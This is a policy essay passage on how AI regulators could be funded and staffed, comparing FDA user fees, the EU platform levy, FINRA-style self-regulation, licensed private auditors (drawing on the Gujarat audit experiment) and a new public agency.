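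Even so, it would take large errors to turn the overall gain into a loss. An overall gain is compatible with Carpenter's findings, because the law both added reviewers and set deadlines. More reviewers can speed up every decision, while a rigid deadline may harm the few that need more time. If that is right, a regulator should take the extra staff and keep the right to extend difficult reviews.

The balance could be different for AI. Delaying an effective cancer drug by a few months can lead to deaths, and researchers can estimate how many. Delaying a new AI model may also postpone large benefits, but users usually have the previous version in the meantime, and one very harmful release could harm many people who never chose to use it.

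### Where cancer-drug reviewers went next

Drug reviewers spend years learning what the FDA wants from an application, which makes them valuable to companies seeking approval. In a short BMJ study, Bien and Prasad (2016) used public records to trace 55 doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies, which is 58% of those who left and 27% of the whole group.

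The study found that reviewers who leave often join the industry, but it does not show that any of them reviewed a drug leniently to get a job there. A specialist in cancer trials has few other places to use that knowledge, so a high proportion would probably join the industry even if companies hired them only for their expertise. The study also covers only one speciality and very few people.

Researchers would need a comparison like the one between SEC lawyers to find out whether the prospect of a job in industry changed FDA reviewers' work. This would be difficult because several specialists and managers contribute to each FDA decision, so one sympathetic reviewer may have little effect on the result.

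A more immediate concern is continuity. If nearly half of a small group leaves, the agency has to hire and train replacements for many of its specialists. An AI overseer with a few dozen evaluators would face the same difficulty.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, and more than one in six employees lost their jobs. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the Division of Drug Information, which answered safety questions from doctors, lost between 75% and 90% of its staff. The paper predicts slower reviews and later detection of side effects.

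The FDA has since published some early measurements. The 2025 figures cover only work it had finished or was due to finish by 30 September of that year.

| Measure | Submissions in fiscal 2024 | Submissions in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority reviews of new drugs on time | 95% | 100% (18 of 39 complete) |
| Standard reviews of new drugs on time | 93% | 100% (4 of 30 complete) |
| On-time replies to companies whose trials the FDA had halted | 91% | 89% |
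| On-time comments on plans to test whether people can use a product correctly | 72% | 86% |
| Staff hired under the fee agreement during the year | 100 | 24 |

So far, the cuts have not clearly slowed decisions on new drugs. The agency blames staff departures for missing its 90% target for comments on usability tests, but it missed that target by more the year before. It also missed two of its ten review targets, but both involved so few applications that a single late decision was enough to miss the target.

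The layoffs may have had little effect on drug reviews because they fell mainly on other staff. The Office of New Drugs' full-time equivalent staff in the programme fell by only 1.6% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. The clearest delays were in supporting work. The FDA postponed a workshop on drug manufacturing because the speakers and policy staff had left or lost their jobs, and it was almost two months late in publishing a report on its own hiring.

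These measures could still miss serious damage. As with the SEC's reviews of company filings, staff can meet a deadline by spending less time on each case. The agency's figures for hours per review can't yet show whether this is happening, because they are three-year averages. Safety problems with drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 may take years to appear, and the team that would have answered doctors' questions about them shrank the most.

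Industry fees did not protect the FDA from the hiring freeze. At the end of fiscal 2025 the agency had $414 million in fees left to carry forward, some of which it needs as a reserve. A presidential order prevented it from advertising jobs to outsiders, and it filled only 17 of the 44 posts it had promised for the year. Fees can replace money that a legislature refuses to provide, but an agency, including an AI regulator funded this way, also needs the legal freedom to hire with them.

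### Negotiating the next agreement

Congress must renew the fee law every five years and has done so six times, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The current version expires on 30 September 2027. If it lapsed, the FDA could no longer collect the fees that pay for most of its reviewers, so legislators have a strong reason to pass whatever the agency and industry have agreed.

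Before Congress votes, the FDA and industry agree on a commitment letter, which lists the deadlines and other promises the FDA makes in return for the fees. In 2022, for example, the health department sent Congress a complete package with proposed legal text, performance goals and a summary of public comments (Congressional Record, 2022).

Industry gets far more negotiating time than anyone else. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the agreement for 2028 to 2032 took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of seven meetings. According to FDA minutes (2026), the last of these took half an hour and confirmed that negotiations with industry had ended.

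The agency publishes short records of both series. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists the topics, which range from the details of fees to the system for detecting side effects after approval. Patient groups could comment on many of the same subjects but did not negotiate the agreement. This resembles the imbalance Wagner describes, in which officials hear mostly from one side.

Industry has used the talks to change an FDA proposal. The agency had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people abroad. By April 2026 the negotiators had replaced it with a $2 million reduction in fees for companies that ran those trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). This was a clear win for companies, but it concerned where they do research rather than how safe a drug must be, and it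 does not show that they captured the FDA's decisions on individual drugs.

The FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026. MichBio, an affiliate of the trade association that helped negotiate the letter, reports in *PDUFA VIII* that it keeps the existing review times. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) describes it as the first such deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and to provide for less hiring. Companies may save money, but the agency would have less help replacing the staff it lost.

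The Chamber of Commerce supports the agreement but complains that the FDA refuses too many applications that it eventually approves. It favours earlier meetings about factory problems, which often hold up drugs with good trial results. Solving those problems sooner could save time for the FDA and drug companies without lowering the standard of evidence.

The FDA can currently extend a review by three months if the company submits major new information. The proposed letter would also let the agency extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If Carpenter is right that reviewers rush difficult decisions, they would probably use the extension for those cases, and fewer of the drugs they approve just before a deadline should later need serious warnings.

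Public comments closed in October 2026, and Congress still has to pass the law renewing the user fees. In November an FDA official predicted that the midterm elections would probably not affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

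## Levies, self-regulatory bodies and private auditors

Drug companies negotiate the terms of their fees with the FDA, but the European Commission charges large online platforms for their supervision without negotiation. It estimates what the work will cost and bills each company for a share. An AI regulator could raise money the same way. A government could also let AI developers fund a private regulator under public supervision, as American stockbrokers do, or license private auditors and require developers to use them.

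### The EU's fee on large platforms

The fee comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the Commission divides its estimated costs for the following year among them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method, which in simplified form is:

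Fee for a service = C × (U × T) ÷ (the sum of U × T for all designated services)

C is the estimated cost of supervision, U is a number that rises with the service's monthly users in the EU, and T adjusts for the number of days in the year on which the service was designated.

No company pays more than 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide net profit in the previous financial year. A company whose group made a loss therefore pays nothing. The Commission adds the shortfall to the other companies' bills until it has covered the whole cost.

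Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of the users. If the largest makes a loss, it pays nothing and the other two owe €30 million and €20 million. If the smallest company's profits then cap its fee at €12 million, the middle one pays €38 million, or 76% of the cost, with 30% of the users.

The fee brings in money reliably. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 (Euronews, 2025) and €54.8 million in 2025. Every company paid the 2025 bill on time, even those suing over it, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

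The Commission used only €42.6 million of its 2025 budget for these tasks and had €15.7 million left over, about half of it because new staff arrived later than planned. The work took the equivalent of 138 full-time staff, two-thirds of them contract agents, who cost an average of €126,839 each, including overheads. That year the Commission sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings and imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million on X. Like the FDA's unspent fees, the surplus suggests that a levy does little to speed up hiring.

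### The dispute over counting users

TikTok and Meta challenged their 2023 fees in court. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the user numbers companies reported. The Commission had relied on estimates from two outside data firms because companies counted users in different ways and some kept their figures or methods confidential.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the Commission had good reason to use one method for every company. But it annulled the decision because the Commission had only attached the method to each company's bill, when it should have put it in a delegated act, a kind of EU regulation that the Parliament and national governments can block. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

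A Commission spokesperson called this "a purely formal correction" (Insurance Journal, 2025). But the Commission appealed two months later, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* records for the Meta case. Both appeals were still pending in March 2026, so the 12-month period had not begun.

By then companies had brought 11 cases over the fee, six of them about the 2025 bills. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), they object to the user figures and to the use of profits from the whole corporate group. The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), and the cap allows a fee that high only if the group earned at least €22 billion. Legislators who want an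 AI levy could avoid some similar litigation by writing the calculation method into the law from the start.

OpenAI will soon be subject to the DSA fee. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026) reports that the service must comply by January 2027. But the fee covers only DSA supervision, so it will not fund the examination of OpenAI's models under the AI Act. OpenAI will also owe nothing in the year after it makes a loss.

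### What a levy would raise from one AI developer

A cap based on profit would exempt Anthropic. The company lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). In the first half of 2026 it lost another $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of that loss was a charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Anthropic would have made a loss in both periods even without these charges.

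The table applies the DSA's rate of 0.05% to several measures of Anthropic's size. The adjusted profit is Anthropic's own figure and excludes share-based pay and donations.

| Basis of the levy | Amount | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit, 2025 | Loss of $42 billion | Nothing |
| Adjusted profit, first half of 2026 | $1.6 billion | $0.8 million |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.3 million |
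| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $16.6 million |
| Revenue at the annual rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | $34 million |

A levy of $34 million would be more than three times what Congress gives the federal testing centre. Anthropic alone could pay for the EU AI Office's whole reported budget with 0.08% of the same revenue. Revenue is therefore a much better basis than profit for a levy on fast-growing developers, although a levy based on the previous year's revenue would lag far behind current revenue, as the EU's fines do.

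User numbers would also be a poor basis for sharing the cost. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so counting visitors to Anthropic's own services would miss many of the people who rely on its models. A model with few users can be as hard to examine as a popular one. New York's new AI office will charge developers pro rata shares of its costs. Sharing costs by revenue would more closely reflect developers' ability to pay, while sharing them by the number of models that need testing would more closely reflect the regulator's workload.

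The DSA fee gives companies less influence over their supervisor than the FDA's fees do, because the Commission sets the total from its own estimate of costs. A company can sue, but it cannot ask for faster decisions in exchange for its money. An AI levy built this way would give the overseer money and rented computing power, but would not change its pay scale, hiring rules or access to models.

### FINRA

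American stockbrokers pay for a regulator that is not part of the government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokers, examines their firms and can fine or expel those that break them. FINRA reports more than 3,200 member firms, with 630,000 registered people. The SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions (Cato Institute, 2026).

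This arrangement frees FINRA from two of the constraints on public AI overseers. FINRA can raise money without waiting for a legislature. For example, a fee change it filed in April took effect as soon as the SEC received it (SEC, 2026). As a private body, FINRA can also pay salaries above the federal limits.

FINRA (2026) says it also requires its staff to take the same qualification exams and continuing education as people in the industry. A similar rule might have helped the SEC examiners who did not understand Bernard Madoff's options trades, though it would not have made them check his answers with anyone else.

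The advocacy group Better Markets found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Other critics object to giving a private body public powers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

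Industry influence is also visible on FINRA's board. In May 2026 its chairman, Scott Curtis, was chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, according to FINRA (2026). That alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, and FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on the board.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA.

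The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea. Their support fits Stigler's theory better than OpenAI's earlier call for a larger federal testing centre did, because a compulsory test would apply to every new competitor. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The Cato Institute suggests that such testing need not cover every model, which would reduce the burden on small developers.

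Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose contributors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, accepts the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but lists problems that its designers would have to solve:

- Developers would be paying for their own evaluation, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Public board members may also acquire interests of their own over time.
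- Test results could be national security secrets, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies.
- Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by industry as a judge of international standards. The public may not trust it if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Developers now grant access one release at a time under confidentiality agreements, and most people able to test frontier models work in the private sector.
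- The science of testing is unsettled, and a certificate can go out of date when the system changes.

The article's first condition is that separate organisations, with separate funding, should set the standards, build the testing tools and carry out the evaluations. Industry could pay for shared tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, but no money from AI companies should fund the standards. Read literally, this would rule out even a compulsory levy, which seems too strict because a developer cannot threaten to withhold a payment the law requires. The condition makes more sense for fees that a company can negotiate or withdraw.

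FINRA's structure may also suit brokers better than AI developers because FINRA has far more members than an AI body would. When 3,200 firms share the cost, each pays 0.03% of it on average, and an ordinary member can do little harm by leaving. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. If membership were voluntary, one developer could force the body to lay off staff by quitting.

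Five developers could afford a good self-regulatory body. Paying 100 evaluators what Anthropic spends on an average employee, including shares, would cost about $128 million a year, or $26 million per developer. The body would have no shares to offer, but it could pay the full amount in cash. Of the proposals, a self-regulatory body is the only one that could nearly close the pay gap.

Access would still depend on law. A 30-day review could give the body influence like the FDA's over drug companies if developers had to wait for a decision before releasing a model. If developers could release the model after 30 days without a decision, a short-staffed body would let risky models through by default, as American law did with new drugs before 1962.

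### Licensed private auditors

A government that cannot hire enough evaluators could instead license private companies that can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking developers, and any regulator that fails to meet the government's goals loses its licence.

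Some states have begun to adopt parts of this approach. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. The draft Great American AI Act would give the federal testing centre a similar licensing role.

The main objection to private auditing is that auditors compete for clients. A developer that can choose its auditor may prefer the most lenient one, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Licensing auditors is meant to prevent this, but it works only if officials can tell when a report is too favorable.

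### The experiment in Gujarat

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence on this problem. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strong on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

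Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. The study covered 473 plants around two large cities and followed them for two years. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

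- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

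Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Comparing these with the auditors' readings showed how often the auditors had lied or erred in a plant's favour.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard in 29% of readings. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Under the new rules, auditors falsely reported compliance 80% less often, a fall of 23 percentage points. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it was not simply the result of the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

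The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to punish violations.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and checks would be a weak incentive if auditors could still win new clients by being known as lenient. Evidence from credit ratings is consistent with this. In one comparison they cite, the ratings of an agency paid by bond issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when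 the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Applying the lesson to AI audits

A law that requires developers to hire their own auditors, as Illinois's will, risks recreating Gujarat's old system, in which auditors were licensed and rotated but still filed false reports. A state could instead collect audit fees from developers, assign the auditors itself and have a public testing institute repeat some of the auditors' tests.

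The repeat tests need not cost much, since the British institute's short cyber tests cost a few thousand dollars per model. Finding enough auditors to assign at random is harder, because few organisations besides METR can do this work, and those that can may already have developers as clients.

Random checks also work less well when there are few audits. If an overseer has a 20% chance of repeating each result, it will catch an auditor who falsifies ten results 89% of the time, but one who falsifies two only 36% of the time. With perhaps a dozen frontier models to audit each year, an AI overseer would need to repeat a much larger share of the work, or check many separate results within each audit.

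Pollution is also easier to verify, because two laboratories that measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar results. Honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same AI model if they use different prompts or token budgets. An AI overseer could reduce this problem by setting the budget and procedure for some tests and leaving auditors free to design others. It should not tie all of their pay to agreement with its own results, because an auditor would then lose money for finding a danger that the overseer missed.

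Private auditors could ease the shortage of technical staff, and government pay limits would not apply to them. But they can examine only what a developer shows them unless the law gives them access. The state also needs some specialists of its own to check the auditors' work and decide what to do when an audit finds problems.

### The case for a new public agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress should create an expert agency instead of relying on these substitutes. They say the US government has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other industries and purposes. They compare this to technical debt in software, where quick fixes save time at first but make later changes harder.

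The main example is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which relied on export controls, along with reported White House pressure on OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The government could act quickly, but outsiders could not easily tell what standard the companies had failed to meet or what they had promised in return.

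Ramzanali and Lenhart also think that supporters of a FINRA for AI misunderstand why FINRA works. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed as well as standards that the industry wrote, and a public agency supervises it. An AI version would have neither a body of federal AI law to enforce nor an experienced agency to supervise it. This objection is strong against self-regulation on its own, but weaker against a plan in which Congress passes the law and sets up the supervisor at the same time.

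The agency they want would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and promote competition. The idea has wide support among scholars and advocates. The Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026) counts more than 20 publications and bills that propose or analyse such an agency. At a February conference, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, gave a blunter reason for creating one when he called the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" (Broadband Breakfast, *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists*, 2026).

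An agency with a broad mandate, covering areas such as privacy and competition as well as AI, could end up like the EU AI Office, with few staff left to examine frontier models. Supporters of self-regulation also argue that AI changes faster than federal agencies can write rules. Congress could deal with both problems by giving the agency a protected budget for model testing and letting it update technical standards without a full rulemaking.

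Each option would fill a different part of the resource gap.

| Option | What it could supply | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Money and rented computing power | Technical staff, pay limits and access to models |
| FINRA-style body | Money, computing power and competitive pay | Guaranteed access, unless the law requires it, and independence from a few large members |
| Licensed auditors | Technical staff and flexible pay | Access to models, and public experts to check the auditors |
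| New public agency | Legal access to information and power to punish | Money, staff and pay, unless Congress provides for them |

These options can be combined. A public agency could charge a levy, pay its specialists on a separate pay scale as the SEC does, and send auditors it chose to developers. Private evaluators could do most of the testing, while officials repeated a sample of the tests and made the legally binding decisions.

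Even a well-funded agency would need protection from the political control that has troubled the federal testing centre. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) leaves open whether a commission or a single director would be better, how the agency could keep working after a change of administration, and how its design could prevent capture. Legal challenges to limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies make the first two questions harder to answer. A fixed term would not protect a director whom the president could dismiss at will. A levy would still make it harder to cut off the agency's funding, and a legal duty to publish test results would make it harder to suppress its findings.
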